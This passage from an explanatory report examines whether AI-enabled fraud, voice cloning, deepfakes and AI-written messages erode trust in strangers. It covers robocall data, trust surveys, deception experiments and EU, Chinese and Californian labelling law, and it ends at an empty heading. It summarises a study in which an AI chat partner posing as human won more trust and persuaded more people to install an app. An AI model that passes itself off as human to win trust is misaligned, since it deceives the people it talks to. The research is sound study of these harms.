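People will still answer some calls if they are important enough. A resident who expects test results from a hospital might value the right call at $60, which lowers the threshold to 15/75, or 20%. British landline users seem to reason in a similar way. In *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024), a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, about half of those who would at least sometimes answer a call with a fraud warning gave fear of missing an important call as a reason. People also still answer numbers they recognise, so the damage is mainly to contact between strangers.

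### The telephone as a precedent

Phone fraud became cheap long before AI could hold a conversation. Robocalls are calls that an automatic dialler makes with a recorded or artificial voice. People in the United States received 4.2 billion of them in April 2026, or about 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). That total includes legal calls, such as schools announcing snow closures.

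In the 1980s, phone companies began sending the caller's number with the call, which gave people their main clue to who was calling before they picked up. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) recounts how fraudsters then learned to falsify the number, a practice known as spoofing. Many fraudsters display a local number or that of a government agency. The FCC, which regulates American telecommunications, can fine illegal robocallers but needs the Justice Department to collect the fines in court. It referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the department actively pursued two.

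Many people avoid calls from numbers they don't know. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) found that 19% of 10,211 American adults said they generally answer, 67% don't answer but check for a voicemail, and 14% ignore the voicemail too. In Britain, Ofcom found that 42% of mobile users who look at the caller's number rarely or never answer one they don't recognise. About seven in ten mobile users who leave some calls unanswered said they wanted to avoid marketing, spam or suspicious callers.

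This caution makes it harder for honest callers to reach people. When American health officials were tracing coronavirus infections by phone in 2020, people who ignored both calls and voicemails were also less willing to cooperate with contact tracing. *UK consumers screen calls amid contact centre trust gap* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that half of the 1,000 British consumers in a 2026 survey had ignored a message from a genuine company because they thought it was fraudulent. MaxContact, which published the survey, serves call centres and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

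Polling firms are an example of honest callers leaving the phone. The response rate for Pew Research Center's phone polls fell from 9% in 2016 to 6% in 2018. Pew's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) names robocalls as one likely cause, since a pollster's number looks much like a telemarketer's. Some phones labelled survey calls for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as spam. Low response made phone polls more expensive, and Pew moved most of its American polling online.

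But response rates had already fallen from 36% in 1997 to 9% by 2012, according to *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019), so the later surge in robocalls can account for only a small part of the decline. People also give other reasons for refusing, such as lack of time and concern about privacy.

People also haven't abandoned phone calls as completely as in the example. Most Americans who don't answer unfamiliar numbers still check their voicemail, which lets them judge the caller with less risk. In Ofcom's surveys, 57% of British mobile users at least sometimes answered unfamiliar numbers in both 2022 and 2024. None of these surveys measured what share of calls were fraudulent, so they can't show whether that share rose because honest callers stopped calling.

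### Distrust of callers and distrust of people

Distrust of phone calls can be much stronger than distrust of strangers in general. In the Marquette Law School Poll, only 6% of Americans trusted an unknown phone seller, compared with 34% who trusted a stranger who starts a conversation. Part of the gap must come from the sales pitch, since the question about conversation mentioned no motive. But the question about a stranger who knocks on the door didn't mention selling either, and only 11% trusted that stranger, so people seem to judge strangers partly by how they make contact.

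The age pattern is better evidence that people can distrust callers without distrusting everyone. Older Americans are more trusting of people in general, so if distrust of callers simply reflected a low opinion of people, they should also trust callers more. But only 2% of those born before 1960 trust the phone seller, compared with 12% of those born in the 2000s. Pew similarly found that adults under 30 were the most likely to answer unknown numbers.

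### Cloned voices

Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's speech. A spoofed number can get someone to pick up, and a cloned voice can then make the caller sound like their daughter. In a "distress scam", the caller uses a relative's cloned voice to describe an emergency and ask for money immediately.

Ordinary phone fraud mainly damages trust in calls from strangers. Voice cloning threatens trust in calls from people one knows, because a familiar voice used to be enough to identify them. Suppose that in a large town, 20 families a year get a real call from a relative who urgently needs money, and two get a fake one. A family that believes the voice will be right 91% of the time. If cloning raises the number of fake calls to 20, it will be right only half the time. The family can often settle the matter by ringing the relative back on their usual number, which isn't an option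 when the caller is a stranger. It may trust the relative as much as before, even if it no longer trusts the voice.

Reported losses from these calls are still small. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses totaling $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article on the bureau's annual report. Distress scams cost just over $5 million. Fraudulent investments made up $632 million of the AI total, often promoted with fake videos of celebrities endorsing them. AARP, which represents older Americans, puts older adults' share of the AI-related losses at $352 million.

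The true total is probably much higher than the reported one, which includes only cases in which victims noticed AI and reported it. The FBI counted $929 million in losses to all romance and confidence scams, and victims linked only $19 million of that, about 2%, to AI. Some victims may also blame AI for fraud that a person carried out without it. Reported cybercrime losses totaled $20.9 billion, so even if losses involving AI were heavily undercounted, plenty of fraud would still not depend on AI.

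Surveys of who has received a cloned call are even harder to interpret, because someone who correctly recognises a clone and someone who wrongly suspects a real caller would give the same answer. Hiya, a company that sells call protection, polled more than 12,000 people in six countries, and nearly one in three said they had received an AI deepfake call in the past year, Telecompetitor reports. In the same poll, 34% said scams had made them trust phone calls less than they had a year earlier.

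### How well people spot fakes

People are poor at recognising AI-made media. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on how well people detect fake images, video, audio and text. On average, people were right about 56% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested cloned voices. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Fakes have improved since these experiments, so people may do worse now, as the German newspaper readers did in their quiz about AI images.

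With accuracy this low, most of the recordings people suspect are real. Suppose 10 of every 100 videos are fake, and a viewer judges both real and fake ones correctly 55% of the time. The viewer will suspect five or six of the fakes and about 40 of the real videos, so about 88% of the suspected videos will be real. Urging people to be more suspicious would not help unless they also got better at telling real videos from fake ones.

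Written fraud used to have more visible flaws. British phone users told Ofcom that they judge a message by whether they were expecting it, whether it asks for something, and its spelling, grammar and tone. Language models can correct the spelling and adjust the tone, but they can't make someone who hasn't ordered a parcel expect one.

### AI conversation partners

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim by text over weeks or months before suggesting a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Language models could do much of this work, and the interviews showed that scam operations already use them widely.

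Gressel and colleagues also tested how much people trust an AI partner they believe is human. For a week, 22 people exchanged texts with two partners, one human and one AI. The participants trusted the AI partner significantly more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. At the end of the week, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI partner, compared with 18% for the human one.

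With so few participants, those percentages represent about ten people versus four. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, which may explain part of the gap. Most participants came from a university, and the researchers had asked them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The human partners were not professional fraudsters. Still, the greater trust is consistent with what Kleinert and colleagues found about AI partners labelled as human.

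Some participants had briefly suspected the AI partner, but nearly all of them decided it was human. Once the participants learned that one of their two partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since oddities that people had explained away now looked like clues. Choosing which of two partners is the machine is also easier than wondering, unprompted, whether a friendly person exists at all.

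One participant could not believe that "my new friend wasn't real". Such a discovery could affect trust in strangers more than a robocall does, because the victim's trust was based on good personal experience that turned out to be false. Gressel and colleagues measured participants' general trust only as a baseline, so their results don't show whether the discovery changed it.

### Political deepfakes

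A fake video can also affect people who don't believe it. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake, an AI-made video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. Some saw only a deceptive clip, while others saw the full video, which revealed that it was fake. About one in six believed that Obama had said the insult, and people who saw a deceptive clip were not significantly more likely to believe it than those who saw the full video. But more than a third of those who saw a clip were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure had less trust in news on social media, though this was a correlation.

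Later experiments also found that political deepfakes are no more convincing than other fake news. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. People were more likely to doubt a scandal if it made their own party look bad, whatever the evidence. Like Vaccari and Chadwick's study, this research used the technology of the time, so the results of both are weak evidence of how convincing current videos are.

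A deepfake can damage its target even when viewers recognise it as fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes a more recent experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage mostly faded within a week. The experiment measured opinions of particular politicians, and a week is too short to show how repeated exposure affects trust in recordings.

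### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Once people know that recordings can be forged, anyone caught on a real one can claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. It can grow even if nobody forges anything, because it depends on how common people think forgeries are. If every politician accused in a scandal video denies the scandal, voters learn nothing from a denial. Voters who think one such video in twenty is fake should then be 95% sure that a given video is real, but only 50% sure if they come to think that half are fake. An innocent politician shown in a fake video also benefits from this doubt, because voters can't tell the fake videos from the real ones.

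*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested the tactic on 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, compared text with video. The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

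| Statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read a written report of the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Calling the story fake also worked better than apologising.

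False denials seem to have worked less well against video than against text, but the comparison was slightly uneven. The politician simply denied the text story but claimed that the video was a deepfake, which is a bolder claim and may have been harder to believe for that reason. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes also fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022, and video offered less protection against false denials in the second experiment.

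*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, allegedly while drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more likely to think the video was fake.

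The two studies used different comparisons, so this result conflicts with the American one less than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology, which confirms that the politician did something wrong. Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Much of the rest may have arisen because apologising lowered the politician's ratings.

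More worryingly, people in the German results who read an apology from one of the politicians still rated the video 4.1 on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 7 (manipulated). On average, they were undecided about footage that the politician had not disputed.

In both sets of experiments, false claims of fakery had no clear effect on trust in the media. Participants in Germany who thought the video was fake did trust the media less, but people who already distrusted the media may have been more likely to doubt the video. A single denial by a politician may be too little to change an opinion formed over years.

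### Photographs could always lie

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argued in 2023 that fears of a collapse of knowledge ignore the history of photography. People have faked photographs for almost as long as cameras have existed. In 1869, the photographer William Mumler faced a fraud hearing in New York over portraits in which ghosts seemed to stand behind his customers. In the 1920s, the *New York Evening Graphic* printed composite pictures of scenes that no photographer had captured. Yet people continued to rely on photographs. Habgood-Coote attributes this more to social norms about how to make and use recordings than to the difficulty of forgery. Newspapers could dismiss photographers who faked pictures, for instance, and courts could ask who had taken a photograph and when. Better forgeries need not destroy trust in recordings as long as those practices hold, and any loss of trust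 that resulted from their failure would have a partly social cause.

The objection is persuasive for news, where editors can check material before the public sees it. The experiment with the German newspaper supports it, since readers who had learned how hard AI images are to spot visited the paper more often. The objection is less persuasive for private calls and messages. No editor checks a call that seems to come from a grandson in trouble, and the person who answers may have only a minute to decide. Software can also produce a different fake for each of thousands of targets, whereas a darkroom forger needed skill and hours of work for each picture.

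Experience with the telephone partly supports both sides. Ofcom found that the share of British mobile users who receive suspicious texts has fallen steadily since 2022, so a channel can improve after suspicious messages become common. American regulators and phone companies have also responded, most recently with systems that authenticate the caller's number. But Americans were still receiving billions of robocalls a month in 2026, 16 years after Congress passed its law against fraudulent spoofing. By then, many people had not answered calls from strangers for years.

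## Whether distrust of messages spreads to people in general

Distrust of a communication channel lowers generalized trust only if people also draw conclusions about others from their experience of that channel. Someone who never answers calls from unknown numbers, for example, may still chat happily with a stranger at a bus stop.

Suppose a landlord gets a warm, detailed email from someone who wants to rent a flat, then learns that an AI system wrote it and that half of it is untrue. The landlord could blame the software, decide that this applicant is a liar, or stop relying on emails from applicants. Generalized trust falls only if the landlord also comes to think that people in general are less honest. Most experiments on AI-written messages measure how someone treats one partner or sender, so they can't show how often people reach that broader conclusion.

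### How much a bad experience counts

An illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on where people put the blame. Suppose someone judges strangers by ten past encounters, six good and four bad, and so gives the next stranger a 60% chance of being honest. The person then has 20 encounters that involve AI-written messages, and 12 of them go badly. Let w be how much each new encounter counts as evidence about people, compared with an ordinary one. The new estimate is

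p = (6 + 8w) / (10 + 20w).

If every encounter counts fully (w = 1), the estimate falls to 14/30, or 0.47. If the person mostly blames the software and each encounter counts only a tenth as much (w = 0.1), it falls to 6.8/12, or 0.57. If a deal makes sense only when at least half of strangers are honest, the person would refuse it at 0.47 but accept it at 0.57.

If a person blames the software, their estimate still falls, but more slowly. Two hundred such encounters at a tenth of the weight lower it as much as 20 at full weight. However, most people also still deal with others without AI in between. If the same person also had 200 ordinary encounters, 60% of them good, the estimate would be 0.58.

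People may also weigh good and bad experiences differently, which matters more than the average weight.

| How the person counts the 20 new encounters | New estimate |
|---|---|
| All fully | 0.47 |
| All at one tenth | 0.57 |
| Bad ones at one tenth, good ones fully | 0.73 |
| Good ones at one tenth, bad ones fully | 0.30 |

There is some evidence for both kinds of imbalance. In the lifeboat conversations, Hohenstein and Jung found that, with extreme answers excluded, students gave the AI about 7.5% of the responsibility for failed conversations and an amount indistinguishable from zero for successful ones. If people excuse one another by blaming the AI, it could even protect generalized trust.

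The apology experiments suggest the opposite. Khadpe and colleagues found that an AI label made the sender of an apology or a thank-you seem less warm, but did not significantly improve the impression left by boasts and blame. Recipients who react this way discount kind messages but still take unkind ones at face value. Both teams asked only about a particular partner or sender, so it is unclear which pattern would be stronger when people judge strangers in general.

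### From one wrongdoer to a whole group

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested how far blame spreads. About 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did nothing wrong.

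Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The misdeed raised the average rating from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbot assistants in general, and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human ones. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so people seemed about as ready to generalize from one human assistant's misdeed as from one chatbot's.

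In a second experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. The misdeed made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but had no significant effect on their view of humans in general when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see humans. They also describe 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, in which an AI system's mistake affected people's views of other AI systems more than a person's mistake affected their views of other people.

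People also have far more experience with humans than with AI, which could produce the same result. If six of someone's ten encounters with an AI system went well, one more bad experience would lower their estimate of its success rate from 60% to about 55%. After 1,000 encounters with humans at the same success rate, one more bad experience would lower the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

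This suggests that a single dishonest stranger does little damage to generalized trust, although repeated bad experiences might do more. But the second experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the name or the wider group stopped the blame from spreading. It could also have missed a small effect. And Ezal was either a person or a machine, whereas the landlord's applicant is a person who used a machine. Recipients who see AI as a tool the sender chose have more reason to blame the sender.

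### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

Suspicion can spread from false messages to true ones. In autumn 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news or reports about the threat of misinformation, depending on their group. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones.

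In the United States, most of the posts lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale. Most also lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. People in Poland became similarly doubtful of true statements, while the effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant.

Even a small increase in doubt can cause more mistakes than it prevents, because most of what people read is true. Suppose 95 of every 100 items are true, and a warning leads readers to reject an extra 10% of the false ones and an extra 2% of the true ones. For every 100 items, readers would avoid 0.5 mistakes but make about two new ones.

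Yet the doubt did not spread far beyond the statements. Most of the posts had no measurable effect on trust in journalists, scientists, the government or other institutions. A week later, the effects on belief had disappeared among the American participants. But two posts are a weak test of what happens when people hear about fakes every day, and the survey had no question about whether most people can be trusted.

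A fall in belief in false items can mean that people have become better at spotting them or simply more suspicious. Researchers separate these with two measures. If H is the share of true items that people accept and F is the share of false items that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling true from false, and a higher c means that they are more suspicious of everything. The table gives an invented example.

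| Reader | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| More suspicious | 70% | 28% | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Better at telling true from false | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | −0.28 |

The suspicious reader is no better than before at telling true items from false ones, but accepts the fewest false items and so would score best on a test that used only false items.

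People tend to err towards suspicion when judging news, even without a warning. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, combined results from 67 papers covering 194,438 participants. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, but in 203 of them, they made slightly more mistakes about true news than about false news. Pfänder and Altay considered it unclear whether training improves people's judgement or only makes them more sceptical.

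The evidence is now more reassuring for psychological inoculation, which uses short games or videos to show people common methods of manipulation before they meet them. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that the training made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. An earlier reanalysis found no such improvement, but it covered only eight studies, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*.

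The effect of a warning therefore seems to depend on its content and its audience. A general message that fakes are everywhere gives people reason to doubt everything, while teaching them about a particular trick also helps them recognise what is genuine. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect AI-made images without making them doubt real ones. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, whether warnings lowered belief in accurate information depended on how much people already trusted the media.

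### From a picture to its publisher

Doubt about a message can extend to the organisation behind it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real news photograph or a similar AI-made image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-made. Those who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less positive about the outlet's quality, even when the photograph was real.

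Adena and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the belief. But only the image was randomly assigned, and people who already think poorly of an outlet may be quicker to suspect its pictures. The German newspaper experiment supports the causal interpretation, because Campante and colleagues randomly assigned the AI quiz and trust fell slightly even in outlets unconnected to it. In both studies, the doubt spread to news organisations, but the researchers did not test whether it also spread to people.

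### Doubting people who might be using AI

Philosophers call the willingness to believe what someone says "epistemic trust". It is closer to generalized trust than confidence in a newspaper is, because it includes trust in ordinary people who post or write to one another. Sahebi and Formosa (2025) argue in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma* that AI puts epistemic trust at risk on social media.

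There is evidence that people tend to believe a message less when AI is involved. This is reasonable when the message is unreliable, but unjust when the writer knows the subject and used AI only to help with the wording. Readers usually can't tell these cases apart, so they can either keep trusting as usual and sometimes be fooled, or trust everyone less and treat honest writers unfairly.

For example, if 70 of 100 AI-assisted posts are reliable, a reader who believes all of them will be wrong 30 times, and one who believes none will be wrong 70 times. Believing them all leads to fewer mistakes, but it may still be the worse choice if the posts give medical advice and one mistake could be fatal.

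Experimental evidence supports the first step of the argument. For *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work. Participants learned that the sender had written it alone, refined it with AI or had AI write all of it. They trusted the message less when AI was involved and were less willing to rely on the information in it. However, they judged one message from one fictional person, so the experiment doesn't show that they would believe other people less.

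Sahebi and Formosa limit their claim to online communication, and the damage may well stay there. But people who are wrongly disbelieved could lose trust in others. If someone writes an honest account of an illness and strangers accuse them of using ChatGPT, they can't blame that bad experience on a machine, because people made the accusation.

### Is trust a fixed trait?

Uslaner argues that people settle their view of strangers early in life, and that generalized trust is a moral outlook they learn mainly from their parents. If he is right, a few bad messages will hardly change it. In the model, such a person starts with 600 good and 400 bad encounters instead of six and four. The 20 new encounters would then lower the estimate only from 0.600 to 0.596, even if the person blamed people fully for every one.

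Surveys that question the same people twice give this view some support. Silver and colleagues report that Pew asked more than 4,000 Americans in March 2020, and again in February 2025, whether most people can be trusted. Despite a pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT in those five years, 75% gave the same answer both times, while 14% became more trusting and 11% became less trusting.

Opinions may have been even more stable than this. An undecided person may say yes one year and no the next without changing their mind. If one answer in seven were a slip of this kind, about a quarter of people would seem to change sides even if nobody's real opinion had changed.

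But trust can change. People who did not live comfortably were more likely than others to lose trust between the two surveys, after adjustment for other characteristics. Silver and colleagues also cite research linking lower trust to losing a job and to experiencing discrimination. Both are serious, personal experiences, and it is usually clear that other people were responsible. Losing one's savings to a fraudster who used a cloned voice is more like them than receiving an AI-written email from a colleague.

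People also differ in whether they trust strangers from the start. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 59% of Americans said it is better to trust people until they prove untrustworthy, and 41% said it is better to wait for proof that they can be trusted. Among those born before 1960, 73% would trust first, compared with 43% of those born in the 2000s. AI could affect people who wait for proof even without changing their view of anyone, because a thoughtful message is no longer much proof that its sender can be trusted.

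### The American decline

If new media reduce generalized trust, the effect might be visible in national surveys. In the United States, the share of adults who say most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to the General Social Survey. Part of that decline happened before most Americans had internet access, and all of it happened before ChatGPT was released.

Much of the decline came from older, more trusting Americans dying and less trusting ones reaching adulthood. Silver and colleagues note that each recent generation is less trusting than the one before it was at the same age. The Marquette Law School Poll shows the same order of generations and how trust within each has changed since 2021.

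| Born | Trusting in 2021 | Trusting in 2026 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 72% | 77% | +5 |
| 1960s | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| 1970s | 59% | 55% | −4 |
| 1980s | 46% | 45% | −1 |
| 1990s | 40% | 43% | +3 |
| 2000s | 23% | 35% | +12 |
| All adults | 55% | 54% | −1 |

Trust rose in four of the six groups, but the overall share of trusting adults stayed between 51% and 55%, partly because the youngest and least trusting group makes up a growing share of adults. This shift will probably continue. If each group were a sixth of the population, 53% of adults would be trusting. Replacing the oldest group with new adults as trusting as today's youngest would lower that to 46% over the next few decades, even if no individual became less trusting. A future fall of this size would not be evidence that AI erodes trust.

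The rise among the youngest is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were quickly eroding trust, since they grew up with social media and were young when chatbots arrived. But the group changed between the surveys. Its adult members were at most 21 in 2021 and up to 26 in 2026, and many of those surveyed in 2026 had been too young in 2021. Those who were already adults in 2021 may have become more trusting with age, or the newcomers may be more trusting than those who turned 18 before them.

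Social media use does not explain the differences in trust between generations well, since it has no consistent link with trust within each generation. But comparing users with non-users would miss an effect on both groups. If social media made young people treat one another worse, those who stayed off it would also have reason to trust less.

In June 2026, 82% of Americans surveyed by the Marquette Law School Poll said that Americans' trust in one another was shrinking, and 5% said it was growing. But the same polls show little change in trust over five years, so people's impressions of a decline are poor evidence that AI, or anything else, is causing one now.

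### Other explanations for the decline

Silver and colleagues discuss several other possible causes but stress that they can't show any of them lowered trust. Economic inequality fits the timing better than the internet does, because the middle class's share of household income has fallen in almost every decade since 1970. People who think the system is unfair may also come to believe that others are profiting at their expense.

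Religion has declined too, and Americans who often attend services are more trusting than those who rarely go. But those who seldom or never pray are more trusting than those who pray often, though other differences between the two groups largely explain this gap. So if religion affects trust, seeing other people regularly may matter more than belief. Americans also spend more time alone and at home than they used to, and Putnam similarly argued that television kept people at home.

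Hostility between Republicans and Democrats has grown over the past few decades, so many people may now think of half the country when asked whether "most people" can be trusted. Some scholars also link ethnic diversity to lower trust, but it is unclear which way the cause runs, since distrustful people may notice more differences between themselves and their neighbours.

Rising education makes the decline harder to explain. About 52% of Americans with a master's degree or higher are trusting, compared with around a quarter of those who did not go beyond high school, and far more Americans have degrees now than in 1972. If education itself makes people more trusting, other causes must have lowered trust by more than the 12 points surveys recorded.

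### Countries where trust rose

Technology alone can't explain the American decline, because trust rose in other countries that adopted the same technology. Silver and colleagues report that in the United Kingdom, Singapore, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, the share of trusting people has grown by roughly 10 points or more in the past twenty years. Sønderskov and Dinesen reported in 2014 that the share of trusting Danes grew from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009, and they attributed the rise largely to better state institutions.

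These countries also became more diverse and less religious, so those changes don't inevitably lower trust either. Their effects may depend on how well a country's schools, courts and welfare system work. Similarly, a new medium could damage trust more where people have little protection against being cheated.

The 36-country comparison by Campante and colleagues gives the same impression. Wider internet use went with higher trust after Facebook arrived. There was no such link before Facebook, and wider television ownership went with slightly lower trust. The comparison covers 197,547 people between 1990 and 2020 and adjusts for lasting differences between countries, trends shared by countries on the same continent, and respondents' age, education and employment.

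In the Facebook period, wider internet use was also associated with lower membership of parties, unions and other organisations. Trust and membership therefore moved in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust in strangers depends mainly on joining groups.

Campante and colleagues did not adjust for national income or the quality of government, so a country whose economy or courts improved could have gained both internet users and trust. Their television figures end in 2005, so they assumed ownership stayed the same afterwards. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that trust always falls as people go online, but it can't rule out that trust would have risen more without social media.

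### What national surveys could reveal about AI

National surveys so far rule out a sudden collapse of trust in the United States. The Marquette Law School Poll found that 54% of adults were trusting in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and the same share in 2026. These figures could hide a large fall caused by AI only if something else had raised trust by about as much. Recovery from the pandemic might have raised it somewhat, but probably not by 10 or 15 points.

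A gradual effect would be much harder to see. With 4,500 respondents a year, chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference between years. If AI lowered trust by half a point a year, the change would take more than four years to stand out. Meanwhile, trust would fall by a similar amount as younger generations replaced older ones, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

The effect could also take years to appear in surveys. If Uslaner is right that people learn to trust when they are young, AI would mostly affect trust among today's children and barely change it among adults. A child who is ten in 2026 will not appear in a survey of adults until 2034, and by then much else about childhood may have changed.

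Even a clear fall in trust would not show what caused it, since few places are without chatbots and people who avoid AI differ in other ways from those who use it. Surveys that follow the same people could help by recording when someone first discovers that a message was fake or AI-written, asking whom they blame, and repeating the trust question a year later. If trust fell only among those who blamed people in general, that would fit the model, although people who were already losing trust might also be more inclined to blame others. Randomised trials could test this more directly by telling some participants that a person was responsible for a deception and others that software was, then asking how much they trust strangers who had nothing to do with it.

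## Labels, verified identity and other protections

Nobody yet knows whether AI will lower generalized trust, but governments and companies have introduced protections against some of the ways it could. Some show people when AI is involved or who is contacting them, while others give people more to lose by being dishonest.

A protection can affect trust, trustworthiness or both. If fraudsters can easily get a badge that reassures buyers, the badge raises trust without making anyone more honest, and more buyers lose money. A fine that deters fraud makes sellers more trustworthy, even if buyers never hear about it and stay as wary as before.

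### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required some forms of disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems must make sure chatbots and AI agents tell people they are AI, and must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and unreviewed AI-written text on matters of public interest.

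Legislators delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems that were on the market before August. Those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has now passed (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

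Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least part of it, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek. The law applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU whether or not they sign.

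Enforcement has barely begun. Poland was the first member state to finish setting up an enforcement office, which opened on 28 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Officials were still drafting common technical standards when the marking duty took full effect.

Non-binding guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain how the rules apply in practice. The table shows what they mean for some common uses of AI.

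| Use of AI | Notice to the recipient | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| A friend has a chatbot write an apology | None | Yes |
| Someone has AI correct the spelling in their own letter | None | No |
| A support worker checks and sends an AI-drafted reply | None | Yes |
| A company's chatbot answers a complaint | That it is AI | Yes |
| A personal agent haggles with a seller | That it is AI, and whom it acts for | Yes |
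| An advertiser publishes a deepfake | A label people can see or hear | Yes |
| A newspaper publishes AI-written news after an editor has reviewed it | None | Yes |

The law therefore leaves out most AI-mediated communication between individuals. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose it, even if they make a deepfake and post it on social media. The company that supplied the tool must still mark the file, but the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the mark. The exemption for newspapers is narrower. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that an editor must review the substance of the text rather than give it a quick look.

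China gives platforms more responsibility. Its labelling rules, introduced in March 2025, took effect that September. AI services must add a visible label to content that could mislead people and a hidden one to the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If there is none, but the uploader says AI made the content or the platform's software detects signs of AI, the platform must show a more tentative notice. Users can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves.

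California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Legislators passed it in 2024 and later moved its start date from January to August 2026. Companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in the content they generate, offer users a visible one and provide a free tool for checking content. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must show people a file's provenance data from January 2027, and camera makers must give users the option to record it from 2028.

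### How labels affect belief

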